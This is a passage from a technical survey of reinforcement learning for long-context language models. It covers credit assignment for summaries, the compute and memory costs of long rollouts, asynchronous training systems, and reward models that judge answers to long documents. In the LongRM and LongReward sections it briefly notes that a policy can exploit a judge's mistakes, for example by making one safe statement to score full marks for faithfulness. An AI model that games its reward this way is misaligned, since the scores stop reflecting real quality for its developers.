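| Plus summary rewards | 56.7 | 47.9 |
| Plus token feedback on actions | 60.3 | 47.1 |
| RECAP (both) | 62.8 | 51.1 |
| Final reward only, 128K window without compaction | 63.8 | 55.5 |

RECAP scored 4.6 points higher on BrowseComp-Plus and 4.3 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than training with the final reward alone. It also used fewer tool calls, perhaps because the agent repeated less of its earlier work. Rewarding the summaries alone did little and slightly lowered the BrowseComp-Plus score. It helped only when the agent also learned to act on its summaries as it would on the full history. The results come from one small model, and the BrowseComp-Plus score, which is based on 150 questions, varied by almost 4 points between runs.

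The last row is a fairer test of compaction than the CompactionRL row, because four windows of 32,000 tokens add up to 128,000. Even with better credit assignment, compaction still scored 1 point lower than the undivided window on BrowseComp-Plus and more than 4 points lower on SWE-bench Verified.

RECAP can also miss omissions that matter only later. It evaluates a summary by the agent's behaviour up to the next compaction, so leaving out a fact doesn't count against the summary if the agent needs that fact only after that point.

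*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses the summaries to decide which actions deserve credit. The agent cites the earlier turns that supplied important evidence, and the method compares these citations across several attempts at the same question. A search gets extra credit if at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cite a similar search. It gets a larger penalty if at least two failed attempts and no successful ones do. This comparison limits the harm from an agent that cites everything. On BrowseComp-Plus, the method beat the best alternative by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and 5.6 with a 32-billion-parameter one, or about seven and five of the 83 test questions. The method is less useful for identifying bad summaries, because every summary in a successful attempt automatically receives credit.

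### Dividing a document among copies of the model

Sandlund's agents can hand parts of a document to new copies of themselves, each limited to 8,000 tokens. This raises the credit problem in another form, because it is unclear what reward a copy should get for its part, or which other attempts GRPO should compare it with when the copies receive different instructions. Sandlund tried RL with an LLM judge scoring the copies, but the results were erratic and the model settled on simpler strategies that worked less well. The final model learned how to divide tasks through SFT on synthetic examples.

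It scored 56.1% at 80,000 tokens on OOLONG-synth, a benchmark of questions that require combining information from an entire document. GPT-5.4, a much larger model that read the whole document, scored 53.9%. At 320,000 tokens the two scored about the same. The training documents were no longer than about 14,000 tokens, so the learned method of dividing the work generalized to documents more than 20 times as long.

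The same model's results on RULER depended heavily on the task. It found every hidden fact at every length up to 320,000 tokens, but when listing the most common words in a text, its score fell from 100% at 10,000 tokens to 18% at 320,000, with only five questions at each length. The copies passed on incomplete word counts, and the common words were spread more thinly in longer documents. Wu and colleagues had anticipated a similar failure in novels. Growing resentment between two characters may be a major theme of a book, but the summary of the whole book will miss it if each sign is too slight to include in a chapter summary.

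## What long rollouts cost

The Qwen Team's first reason for keeping RL prompts short was that long ones take a lot of computation. A long prompt mostly adds arithmetic, while a long answer mostly adds waiting time because the model has to write it one token after another. Both take up GPU memory. Capping prompt length therefore saves only part of the computation, time and memory that long rollouts need.

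### The arithmetic for one model

Qwen2.5-7B-1M is a convenient example. It is the smaller of the two open models that the Qwen Team released with million-token contexts. According to the *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report*, it has 28 layers, each with 28 query heads and 4 key-value heads. In attention, the model compares each token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, then blends those tokens' values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query better. Each head uses vectors of 128 numbers. The model has about 6.5 billion parameters, excluding its token embeddings.

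The number of operations needed to prefill a prompt of $n$ tokens is roughly

$$2Nn+2Ldn^2$$

where $N$ is the 6.5 billion parameters, $L$ is the 28 layers and $d$ is the combined width of the query heads, which is 28 × 128 = 3,584. The first term covers the parameters, each of which takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The second covers attention. There are about $n^2/2$ pairs of tokens, and each pair takes about $4d$ operations per layer, half for comparing query with key and half for blending in the value.

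| Prompt length | Parameters | Attention | Total | Attention's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 5.3 × 10¹³ | 0.3 × 10¹³ | 5.7 × 10¹³ | 6% |
| 65,536 | 0.9 × 10¹⁵ | 0.9 × 10¹⁵ | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 50% |
| 131,072 | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 3.4 × 10¹⁵ | 5.2 × 10¹⁵ | 67% |
| 1,048,576 | 0.1 × 10¹⁷ | 2.2 × 10¹⁷ | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ | 94% |

Increasing the length 32 times, from 4,096 to 131,072 tokens, multiplies the arithmetic by about 91. The last row is consistent with the Qwen Team's observation that attention can take more than 90% of the processing time at a million tokens.

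In this model, attention takes more computation than everything else combined only above about 65,000 tokens. Below that, total computation grows not much faster than prompt length. Raising the Qwen Team's limit from 8,192 to 32,768 tokens would have made the longest prompts take about five times as much computation to process, rather than the 16 times expected if computation grew with the square of the length.

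Memory grows in proportion to length. During decoding, the GPU keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. With 2 bytes per number, each token takes 2 × 28 × 4 × 128 × 2 = 57,344 bytes, or 56 KiB, for its keys and values across all layers, so one sequence of 131,072 tokens takes 7 GiB. An 80 GB GPU that also holds the model's weights has room for about eight such sequences, or about 270 sequences of 4,096 tokens.

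That difference matters because decoding depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic. At every step, the GPU reads all the weights from memory, whether it is adding a token to one rollout or to 200. When long caches leave room for only a few rollouts, the GPU produces only a few tokens each time it reads the weights.

### Long prompts and long answers

Suppose a model produces eight rollouts for each of two tasks: a question about a long contract and a competition maths problem.

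| | Contract question | Maths problem |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 131,072 tokens | 500 tokens |
| Each answer | 1,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
| Prefill, once for all eight | 5.2 × 10¹⁵ | 0.01 × 10¹⁵ |
| Decoding eight answers | 0.5 × 10¹⁵ | 5.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| Total operations | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ | 5.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| Decoding steps in sequence | 1,000 | 32,000 |

The two tasks need about the same amount of arithmetic, but the maths problem takes much longer. The GPU can work on the eight answers in parallel, but it must generate the tokens within each answer one at a time. If each step takes 20 milliseconds, decoding takes 20 seconds for the contract question and almost 11 minutes for the maths problem.

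The compute needed for the contract question is manageable partly because all eight rollouts start from the same text. The system can prefill the contract once and reuse the cache for every rollout. Prefilling it separately for each rollout would make the total compute about seven times as high.

An agent generates many tokens in sequence and must also prefill each new tool result. If the system drops the agent's cache while a tool is running, it has to process the whole history again.

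### The training pass

Once the rollouts are scored, the training software runs each prompt and answer through the policy again to compute the weight update. This takes a forward pass, like prefill, and a backward pass that requires about twice as much arithmetic. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass. Storing all of them for a long sequence would take a huge amount of memory, so developers commonly store only the input to each layer and recompute the rest when the backward pass reaches that layer. Recomputation adds about one more forward pass, which brings the total arithmetic to about that of four forward passes.

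Even this reduced storage is large. In the 7B model, each layer's input is 3,584 numbers per token, or 196 KiB per token across 28 layers. A sequence of 131,072 tokens therefore needs 24.5 GiB, 3.5 times as much as its KV cache. Developers can split a sequence across several GPUs, but the GPUs then have to exchange data at every layer.

Training software also often processes each rollout as a separate sequence, even when the rollouts share a prompt. In the contract example, the policy would then process the contract eight more times, each time using as much compute as four forward passes. That is about 30 times the arithmetic of generating the rollouts. For the maths problem, the ratio is only about four. Sharing the prompt across the group would remove most of the extra work, but the training software has to support it. A KL penalty adds a further forward pass by the reference model. DPO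 has the same kind of training pass, and SoLoPO reduced the compute used there.

### Why a few slow rollouts hold up a whole batch

Published measurements mostly concern long answers. Sheng, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Laminar* that generating rollouts takes up to 83.1% of the running time on reasoning tasks in synchronous systems, which finish every rollout in a batch and train on them before starting the next batch with the updated policy. Their own experiments used prompts of at most 2K tokens and answers of at most 16K. In *Seer*, Qin, He and colleagues (2025) break down the running time for three models, two training on maths and the third, Qwen2-VL-72B, on a mixture of text and image problems.

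| Model | GPUs | Average answer | Longest answer allowed | Time on rollouts | Time on training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonlight | 32 | 22,386 tokens | 65,536 tokens | 84% | 14% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 128 | 7,615 tokens | 40,960 tokens | 63% | 31% |
| Kimi K2 | 256 | 38,959 tokens | 98,304 tokens | 87% | 10% |

(The remaining time went on sending the new weights to the GPUs that generate rollouts.)

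Limiting prompt length would save little of this time, because most of it went to generating answers. The share of time spent on training was highest for the model with the shortest answers. That share would probably be even higher in a run with long prompts and short answers, for the reasons given above.

Much of the rollout time is wasted waiting for the longest rollouts to finish. Sheng and colleagues found that on some tasks the longest 1% of rollouts were at least ten times the median length. Most of the GPUs are idle while the last few rollouts in a batch finish, and in the Qwen2-VL-72B run this wait took up nearly half of the rollout time. Adding GPUs hardly helps, because each rollout has to be generated one token at a time, and a GPU takes almost as long to advance eight rollouts by one token as to advance 64.

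Early in the batch, many rollouts run at once and their caches grow quickly, in some cases from a few hundred megabytes to tens of gigabytes each. When memory runs out, the system has to evict some of these caches and recompute them later.

Qin and colleagues reduced both kinds of waste without changing the RL algorithm. They found that answers to the same prompt tend to have similar lengths, so their system runs one answer from each group early and uses its length to predict the others. It can then start the groups that are likely to be slow first. It also divides rollouts into short segments and moves them between machines as memory allows, keeping their caches in a shared store. The system raised rollout throughput by 44% to 104% and shortened the final stretch by 72% to 94%. The drawback is mostly the added engineering, since a single batch can produce tens of terabytes of cache.

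### Partial rollouts

The simplest way to avoid waiting is to start more rollouts than necessary and discard any that are unfinished when the batch is full. But this biases training towards short answers. Suppose only two of eight answers to a hard problem are right, and both are long. If the system discards them, the other six all score zero, so GRPO gets no training signal from that problem.

*APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps the unfinished answers instead. It starts 512 rollouts, stops when 256 have finished, and trains on those. After the update, it resumes the rest from where they stopped. With two small Qwen3 models training on maths problems, throughput rose by 22.5% on average, with gains of about 34% for GRPO and about 10% for DAPO.

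With partial rollouts, about 40% of the tokens in a typical batch came from earlier versions of the policy, but final accuracy on a set of competition problems was 2.1 points higher on average. Most of that gain came from two of the twelve comparisons, which improved by 8.2 and 12.8 points. The other ten ranged from −1.6 to +2.6, so the safer conclusion is that partial rollouts did not hurt accuracy in these tests.

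Partial rollouts are less attractive for long contexts. A cache computed with the old weights doesn't match the new ones, so the system normally has to prefill the whole sequence again when it resumes. For the 7B model at 131,072 tokens, this adds 5.2 × 10¹⁵ operations after every interruption. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to avoid partial rollouts, and also notes that a single answer may then come from several versions of the policy.

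### Training on slightly outdated rollouts

In asynchronous RL, generation and training don't wait for each other. The system trains on whatever rollouts have finished, even if they came from a policy that is a few updates old. The updates can then reinforce or discourage choices the current policy would no longer make. Qin and colleagues note that many developers still prefer synchronous training because it tends to converge better and is easier to debug and reproduce.

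Hu and colleagues let each rollout finish under the version of the policy that began it. Several versions run at once on different machines, and the system limits their age so that the oldest rollouts don't fall too far behind the newest policy. As rollouts on the older versions finish, the system gives their machines to the newest version and moves any remaining rollouts, with their caches, to another machine running the same version. This made rollouts up to 8.2 times as fast and whole training steps up to 2.12 times as fast. Whole steps speed up less because the training pass still takes time. If generation takes 60% of a step, making it 8.2 times as fast makes the whole step about 2.1 times as fast. Meituan used the system on thousands of processors to train LongCat-Flash-Thinking, which has 560 billion parameters.

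Sheng and colleagues' system also generates each rollout with a single version of the policy. It stores the latest weights in ordinary computer memory, and each group of GPUs fetches them when it is ready. On clusters of up to 1,024 GPUs, it processed an average of 2.56 times as many tokens per second as a synchronous system, and about 5.5 times as many at best. The reward rose only 1.77 times as fast for a 7B model and 1.59 times as fast for a 32B one. The comparison isn't exact, because the throughput figures cover more cluster sizes, but it is a reason to be careful with claims based on throughput alone. Of the other systems they tested, the synchronous one learned fastest, even though the asynchronous ones processed more tokens. They attribute this to outdated rollouts and, in one case, to answers that mixed several versions of the policy. This finding conflicts with Zhou and colleagues'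 results, but the runs differed in scale, software and algorithm.

### One rollout per prompt

GRPO makes the waiting problem worse because it can't calculate an advantage until every rollout in the group is finished. If one rollout in ten is very slow, 57% of groups of eight will contain at least one slow one. The rollouts that finished early become more outdated until the rest are done.

Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, therefore generate one rollout per prompt and train on it as soon as it finishes. With no group average for comparison, they need a value network, as in PPO. This roughly doubles the memory needed for training, and the network has to be accurate because there are no other answers to even out its errors. They trained it extensively beforehand, updated it twice for every policy update and froze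 its attention layers, which had made its training unstable. Results were clearly worse when they instead used the average of the last eight rewards on the same prompt as the expected score.

They also ignore tokens whose probability has changed too much since the policy generated them. In their maths runs, a token counts only if its current probability is between 0.7 and 6 times its original value. Ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 updates in the same asynchronous set-up, but adding this rule made it stable. The score on SWE-bench Verified was 23.0 before RL and 27.0 with GRPO and this rule, and switching to single rollouts raised it to 29.8. The maximum length was 128K tokens.

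Wan and colleagues had dropped the value network for QwenLong-L1, but both choices make sense because the tasks differ. QwenLong-L1 read long documents and wrote fairly short answers, so a value network would have had to process those documents too, without much reducing the time spent waiting for rollouts to finish. Agents' rollouts vary greatly in length, so that waiting can outweigh the extra computation of another network. Z.ai used the single-rollout method, along with CompactionRL, to train GLM-5.2.

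### DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash

By September 2026, DeepSeek was using asynchronous generation for nearly all of its RL, as *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes. The same GPUs alternate between rollouts and training, and the system is designed to keep a fixed number of rollouts in progress. DeepSeek first added new prompts a whole batch at a time, which made the training metrics oscillate. It then added a prompt whenever a group of rollouts finished, but slow rollouts held up their groups. The final version counts finished rollouts from any group and starts a new prompt once enough have finished to make room for another group.

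Short answers finish first and would dominate the early batches, so DeepSeek can discard some of them and limit how many rollouts each dataset has in progress. It also limits how outdated a batch can be and excludes the most outdated tokens from the update. When it interrupts a rollout, it saves the KV cache and continues from it under the new weights. This avoids another prefill, the extra computation that Hu and colleagues objected to, but the policy then works from keys and values that an earlier version computed. DeepSeek reports no measurement of how this affects the trained model.

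The larger savings come from the model's design. Many of its layers share keys and values and store them in compressed form, so the main cache takes 890 bytes per token, about a sixty-fourth of what Qwen2.5-7B-1M needs. A million tokens take less than 1 GiB, compared with 56 GiB for the much smaller Qwen model. The computation for each new token rises by only a quarter as the context grows from 4K to 1 million tokens. By the same reasoning as above, it would rise about thirtyfold in the Qwen model.

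DeepSeek also reports that it ran RL with contexts of up to 1 million tokens, which *DeepSeek-V4* had left unclear. Raising the limit to that length kept improving results on very long tasks, such as those in Terminal-Bench 3.0. As with Kimi K3, the limit doesn't show how long a typical rollout was.

Agents also need computers to work on, which a calculation based on tokens leaves out. Training the model required millions of simultaneous sandboxes, the isolated environments in which agents run programs and edit files. DeepSeek ran more than 2,500 sandboxes on each machine, outside the GPU cluster, so that a slow program wouldn't tie up the GPUs.

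### At most one bit per rollout

Even a perfectly efficient system might learn little from a long rollout. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this argument in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. If the only feedback on a rollout is whether it succeeded, the rollout provides at most one bit of information. With a success rate of $p$, the average is

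$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time and only 0.29 bits when it succeeds 5% of the time.

In pretraining, by contrast, the model can learn from predicting every token. Ord estimates that a token provides up to 16 bits early on and about 3 bits for most of the run. At 3 bits per token, 10,000 tokens of pretraining text provide about 30,000 bits, while a rollout of 10,000 tokens provides at most one. For an agent that writes a million tokens per task, the ratio is about 3 million to one. A right-or-wrong score also provides at most one bit whether the prompt has 4,096 tokens or 131,072, although the longer prompt takes 91 times as much arithmetic to read.

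Ord acknowledges several limits to the argument. It puts an upper bound on how much a model could learn but doesn't measure how much the model does learn. Some bits are also far more useful than others. Whether an attempt worked is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a careless forum comment hardly matters. And a score with partial credit can carry more than one bit, although Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few.

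Work described in earlier sections suggests a stronger reply, that feedback doesn't have to be a single score. Long-MDR and RECAP, for instance, provide feedback on individual tokens without extra rollouts. The one-bit limit applies to pass-or-fail rewards, and developers can avoid it wherever they have a trustworthy source of more detailed feedback.

A model that already has most of the necessary skills may not need much information from its rewards. In *Beyond Reward Engineering*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 102,400 rollouts with inputs of up to 64K tokens. Even if each reward provided four bits, the total would be about 50 kilobytes, yet the model's average on seven long-context benchmarks rose by 7 points. The RL presumably made existing habits, such as checking the whole document, more frequent rather than teaching them from scratch.

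Ord thinks RL succeeds because it teaches narrow skills in depth, while pretraining produces breadth. If so, developers should be cautious about expecting RL on short prompts to change behaviour on long ones. But Ord is writing about subjects and skills, and models may generalise more easily across lengths than across subjects.

### Longer answers learn more slowly but reach a higher ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how results improve with computation. Most of their runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems, and the longest single run took 100,000 GPU-hours. They found that the share of unseen problems the model solved followed an S-shaped curve:

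$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting score, $R_C$ is the score after an amount of computation $C$, and $A$ is the ceiling the score approaches. $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the computation needed for half of the possible gain, and $B$ determines how steeply the curve rises. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run, and the second half of the run followed the forecast closely.

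They then raised the limit on generated text from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000. Progress was slower at first, with a lower $B$ and a higher $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$. But the ceiling $A$ was higher, and the run with the 32,000-token limit eventually overtook the other. To illustrate with invented values, suppose a run with a short limit and a run with a long limit both start at 0.30. The short-limit run has $A$ = 0.60, $B$ = 2 and $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ = 2,000 GPU-hours, and the long-limit run has $A$ = 0.65, $B$ = 1.5 and $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ = 4,000.

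| GPU-hours | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| 16,000 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 64,000 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

A developer who stopped at 4,000 GPU-hours would conclude that long answers waste computation. Small experiments may therefore be biased against long-context RL. Some of the comparisons in earlier sections, such as SoLoPO's, were very small by this standard.

The result may not extend to long prompts, however, because Khatri and colleagues limited prompts to 2,048 tokens and gave the extra length to the model's reasoning. Larger batches raised the ceiling too, and a larger model overtook the 8B one with a sixth of the RL computation.

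Their experiments also favour asynchronous training. It reached about the same ceiling as a more conventional setup with less computation, and it worked best when the policy being trained could run up to eight updates ahead of the one generating rollouts. Small rounding differences between the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them can lower the ceiling. In one comparison, using higher precision in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. So developers should be careful with approximations that reduce the computation for long rollouts. The Qwen Team, for instance, made prefill three to seven times as fast at a million tokens by skipping most of the attention comparisons. They did this for serving users, and using the same method in RL could create a larger mismatch between generation and training.

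### The price of a run with 64K-token inputs

Xu and colleagues report enough detail to work out how much compute a long-context run needs. They used H100 GPUs, with eight rollouts per prompt, inputs up to 64K tokens and answers up to 16K.

| Model | GPUs | Hours | Updates | GPU-hours | GPU-seconds per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 16 | 22 | 100 | 352 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16 | 50 | 100 | 800 | 28 |
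| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 32 | 14 | 50 | 448 | 32 |

(The last model has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token.)

At $3 per GPU-hour, these runs would cost between about $1,100 and $2,400, which a university group could afford, let alone Alibaba. The true cost was somewhat higher, because a 30-billion-parameter model had first attempted every question four times to find those of suitable difficulty, and a separate model graded some of the answers. Many inputs were also well below the 64K limit, and full-length inputs would cost more. Failed runs add to the cost too, and QwenLong-L1's researchers had to deal with unstable training on long inputs.

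If the GPU-hours for the 8B run grew with input length as fast as prefill does in the Qwen2.5-7B example, inputs four times as long would take about 8,000 GPU-hours, and inputs 16 times as long, up to a million tokens, would take about 110,000. These estimates are rough, since the models differ and decoding doesn't grow at the same rate. For comparison, Khatri and colleagues put the RL stage of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a leading reasoning model of early 2025, at 100,000 GPU-hours. A large developer could afford such a run, but it would want good evidence that the model learned something with a million-token limit that it didn't learn with 64K. Designs like DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's considerably reduce the compute needed.

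The compute needed for long rollouts therefore doesn't rule out long-context RL, but it limits how long the inputs can reasonably be. It may well explain why a developer in 2024 didn't run RL at 262,144 tokens, especially with models much larger than 8 billion parameters. It is a weaker explanation for stopping at 8,192, where attention accounts for only about a tenth of the compute used to read a prompt in the 7B model. Xu and colleagues could also score their rollouts against known answers, but a developer training on human preferences would have needed something that could judge the answers, however little compute the rollouts took.

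## Whether reward models can judge answers to long inputs

The Qwen Team's second reason for using short prompts was that few reward models could usefully score answers to long ones. A reward model learns from human comparisons, and people need a lot of time to compare answers about long documents. A text of 100,000 tokens has about 75,000 words, which take five hours to read at 250 words a minute. Someone who has read it can compare many answers about it, but a reward model needs comparisons from many different documents. Reading 10,000 documents of that length would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work.

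Annotators could save time by searching the document for facts stated in each answer, such as dates, but this won't reveal what the answer has left out. In *Gavel*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) tested 12 leading models on summaries of legal cases, whose documents often exceeded 100,000 tokens in total. The models were more likely to omit key information than to invent it, so these searches would miss the more common error. Checking the evaluation method took 160 hours of human annotation.

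### Why a reward model can ignore the document

A reward model trained on short pairs may learn very little about whether an answer matches its source. For a better answer $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$ to the same prompt $x$, training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Anything that depends on the prompt alone cancels in the subtraction, so the prompt matters only where it changes which answer is better. In ordinary preference data, the clearer or more thorough answer often wins whatever the prompt, so the model can fit many comparisons from the answers alone. Such a model might prefer a well-organised answer that wrongly gives a contract's notice period as 30 days to a blunt one that correctly gives it as 60.

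*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports that, on reasoning problems, deleting the question generally changed reward models' scores less than deleting parts of the worked solution. This is less of a concern there because a worked solution often makes the question easy to guess. But an answer about a contract doesn't reveal what the contract says, so a reward model that relies on the answer alone can't detect when the answer is false.

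### How Long-RewardBench ranks answers

Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *LongRM*, built a benchmark called Long-RewardBench to measure the problem. They constructed it as follows:

1. They took questions, documents and correct answers from existing long-context test sets.
2. They had various models answer the questions. In half of the pairs, both answers came from the same model, and the researchers made one worse by tampering with its input, for instance by removing the evidence or cutting off part of the document.
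3. They scored each answer with an automatic metric suited to the task, and ranked the answers by score.

The benchmark has 1,000 pairs and 900 rankings of two, three or four answers. The pairs cover question answering, summaries, learning from examples in the prompt, safety, citations, code and maths. Inputs run from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens.

In a preliminary experiment, Tang and colleagues tested four generative judges, which write out a verdict and an explanation. The tasks were questions about a single document and artificial reasoning problems, with 150 pairs at each of seven lengths. Most judges did well on inputs under 1,000 tokens, and one was right almost every time on the document questions. At 4,000 tokens all four fell below 50%, the score expected from guessing, and none consistently recovered at greater lengths. Llama-3.3-70B scored zero on the reasoning problems at 128,000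 tokens.

A longer context window didn't fix this. When the researchers used two standard methods to extend a 7-billion-parameter reward model's window from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the model got somewhat better at judging long inputs but much worse at judging short ones.

### Training LongRM in two stages

Training the judge required reliable verdicts on long inputs, which strong models often couldn't provide. Tang and colleagues therefore picked out the relevant passages and had a strong model judge the answers from those alone. They then put the discarded text back around the passages and fine-tuned the new judge to give the same verdict from the full input, a short-to-long step like LongPO's. They also mixed in ordinary short examples so that the judge wouldn't lose its existing skills.

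The second stage addressed cases where a judge's explanation contradicted its verdict, such as when it might explain that answer A cites the right clause and then choose B. To make training pairs, the researchers had several strong models score the two answers separately and explain their scores. They treated the explanation behind the most widely agreed score as better and explanations behind outlying scores as worse. They trained the judge on these pairs with the objective from LOGO, a variant of DPO. Both stages together took at most 36 hours per model on eight A100 GPUs.

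### What the LongRM scores mean

The table below gives the main results as percentages. The pairs column weights the seven tasks by their number of examples.

| Judge | Pairs | Two answers | Three answers | Four answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing, as reported | 50 | 50.0 | 16.7 | 4.2 | 37.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59 | 39.1 | 14.4 | 8.6 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41 | 27.3 | 19.4 | 13.4 | 31.3 |
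| Qwen3-8B, trained as a LongRM | 61 | 38.3 | 20.1 | 17.6 | 43.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 72 | 41.0 | 20.3 | 16.2 | 50.1 |

On these figures, training lifts Qwen3-8B from below chance to slightly ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger proprietary model.

Poor judgement alone can't explain scores far below chance. Con-J-Qwen2-7B, a reward model, scored 0.8% on pairs at 128,000 tokens. It probably rarely gave a usable verdict, which counts as a wrong answer. If it had given a clear verdict every time, developers could have reversed its verdicts to get an almost perfect judge. A judge that guesses on half of the pairs and gives unusable responses to the rest would score 25%, almost exactly what the original Qwen3-8B scored at that length. Tang and colleagues also blame badly formatted responses. Some of LongRM's gain therefore comes from learning to respond in the required format. The first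 training stage, which taught both the format and the judging, accounted for 7.3 of the 12.6 points gained.

The figure of 37.5 for guessing is also doubtful. It is based on counting a ranking only if the whole order is right, which happens by luck one time in six with three answers and one time in 24 with four. But the formula in *LongRM* gives partial credit for each answer in the right position, so guessing would earn 33.3% with three answers and 25% with four. The reported scores fit that formula. For instance, 300 all-or-nothing rankings couldn't produce the reported 20.1%, because 60 correct rankings would give 20.0% and 61 would give 20.3%. With partial credit, guessing would average 43.4 overall, barely below the trained judge's 43.9. The judge clearly beats guessing on pairs but does worse than guessing on all three kinds of ranking.

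Skywork-Reward-V2 is a useful comparison because it outputs a single number, so it can't produce a garbled verdict. Without this long-context training, it beat both LongRM and Gemini. Training it on the long data raised its overall score by about 2 points but left its accuracy on pairs at 72%.

Even so, when it had to rank two answers, it agreed with the reference order only 41% of the time. Gemini also scored below 50% on this task, which suggests that some of the reference rankings are wrong. For summaries, Tang and colleagues scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that a summary shares with a reference summary, allowing gaps. A faithful summary in different wording can score lower than a less faithful one that uses the reference's phrases. The researchers chose answers whose scores differed clearly, but the higher-scoring summary isn't always more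 faithful.

The full results don't show a general collapse at 4,000 tokens either. On pairs from all seven tasks, Llama-3.3-70B fell from 74.9% at that length to 36.5% at 128,000 tokens, but Gemini rose from 57.9% to 80.9% and Qwen2.5-72B from 61.4% to 80.8%. Longer documents shouldn't be easier to judge, so the scores probably rose because the mix of tasks changes with length. For instance, Gemini got only 37.9% of the safety examples right, and none of those is longer than about 16,000 tokens.

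Tang and colleagues used LongRM to choose fine-tuning examples, not as the reward in RL. A model wrote two answers to each of 4,000 prompts of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, and the researchers trained it on whichever answer LongRM scored higher. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's average on a set of long-context tasks from 34.97 to 35.90 and Qwen3-8B's from 37.81 to 38.01. Choosing answers with the same judges before their long-context training lowered both averages slightly, so LongRM was better, but its gains were very small. RL would be a harder test, because the policy can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

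### LongReward: checking an answer piece by piece

An LLM judge can avoid reading the whole document at once. *LongReward* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2024) uses GLM-4, a general-purpose model, to score each answer from 0 to 10 on four qualities. The reward is the average of the four scores.

For helpfulness and logicality, the judge is given only the question and the answer. It checks whether the answer meets the request and whether its parts are consistent with one another.

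Faithfulness means that the document supports what the answer says. The judge splits the answer into factual statements, and a search system retrieves the five most relevant passages of 128 tokens for each one. The judge then gives each statement a value $a_i$ of 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support or 0 for none. With $n$ statements, the score is

$$\frac{10}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i$$

If the passages fully support two statements out of four and partly support another, the score is 6.25.

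Completeness means the answer covers everything relevant. The judge reads the document in chunks of 4,096 tokens and extracts the information relevant to the question. It then compares the answer with the combined extracts.

The two checks catch different mistakes. In the earlier contract example, an answer of "30 days" could get full marks for faithfulness if the search finds the original clause but misses the amendment. The completeness check may catch this error because the judge reads every chunk, including the one that changes the period to 60 days. Each check also makes the other harder to exploit. A policy could get a perfect faithfulness score by making one safe statement, but it would lose marks for completeness.

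Zhang and colleagues tested the scores against human judgement on 464 pairs of answers to questions about long documents:

| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Reward model that never sees the document | 58.3% |
| GLM-4 comparing the two answers directly, with the document | 57.1% |
| LongReward | 66.2% |
| LongReward without faithfulness | 57.8% |
| LongReward without completeness | 57.8% |

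When GLM-4 was given the document and asked which answer was better, it was no more accurate than a reward model that hadn't seen the document. Splitting the task into small checks raised accuracy by about 9 points, but removing either of the checks against the document erased the gain. The resulting 66.2% is not far below the roughly 70% that OpenAI's reward models achieved on short prompts with contractors whose ratings they hadn't been trained on. A 2024 judge could therefore score long inputs almost as well as a 2022 reward model scored short ones, as long as it didn't have to process the long text all at once.

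### What LongReward added to training

The researchers started with Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B after SFT on documents of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. Each model wrote ten answers to every prompt, LongReward scored them, and the researchers paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers for DPO. On two sets of long-context tasks, the average score rose from 55.0 to 59.9 for Llama and from 56.6 to 62.1 for GLM. Two of the researchers compared anonymised answers to the 50 LongBench-Chat questions. They preferred Llama's answers after DPO on 54% of the questions and its answers from before DPO on 8%.

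Pairs chosen by the reward model that wasn't given the document also raised the averages, to 56.2 and 59.9. These gains were about a quarter of LongReward's for Llama and 60% of LongReward's for GLM, so general answer quality accounts for a good part of the improvement.

The answers also became longer. Llama's went from about 22 factual claims to 33. The share of claims that the documents supported rose from 91.9% to 92.9%, but the number of unsupported claims per answer still increased, from about 1.8 to 2.3.

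Zhang and colleagues then combined these long pairs with ordinary short ones. The figures for no preference training come from the SFT models.

| Preference data | Llama: LongBench-Chat | Llama: LongBench | Llama: MT-Bench | GLM: LongBench-Chat | GLM: LongBench | GLM: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8 | 50.1 | 7.12 | 64.8 | 53.8 | 7.37 |
| Short | 70.6 | 54.5 | 7.48 | 67.0 | 56.3 | 7.62 |
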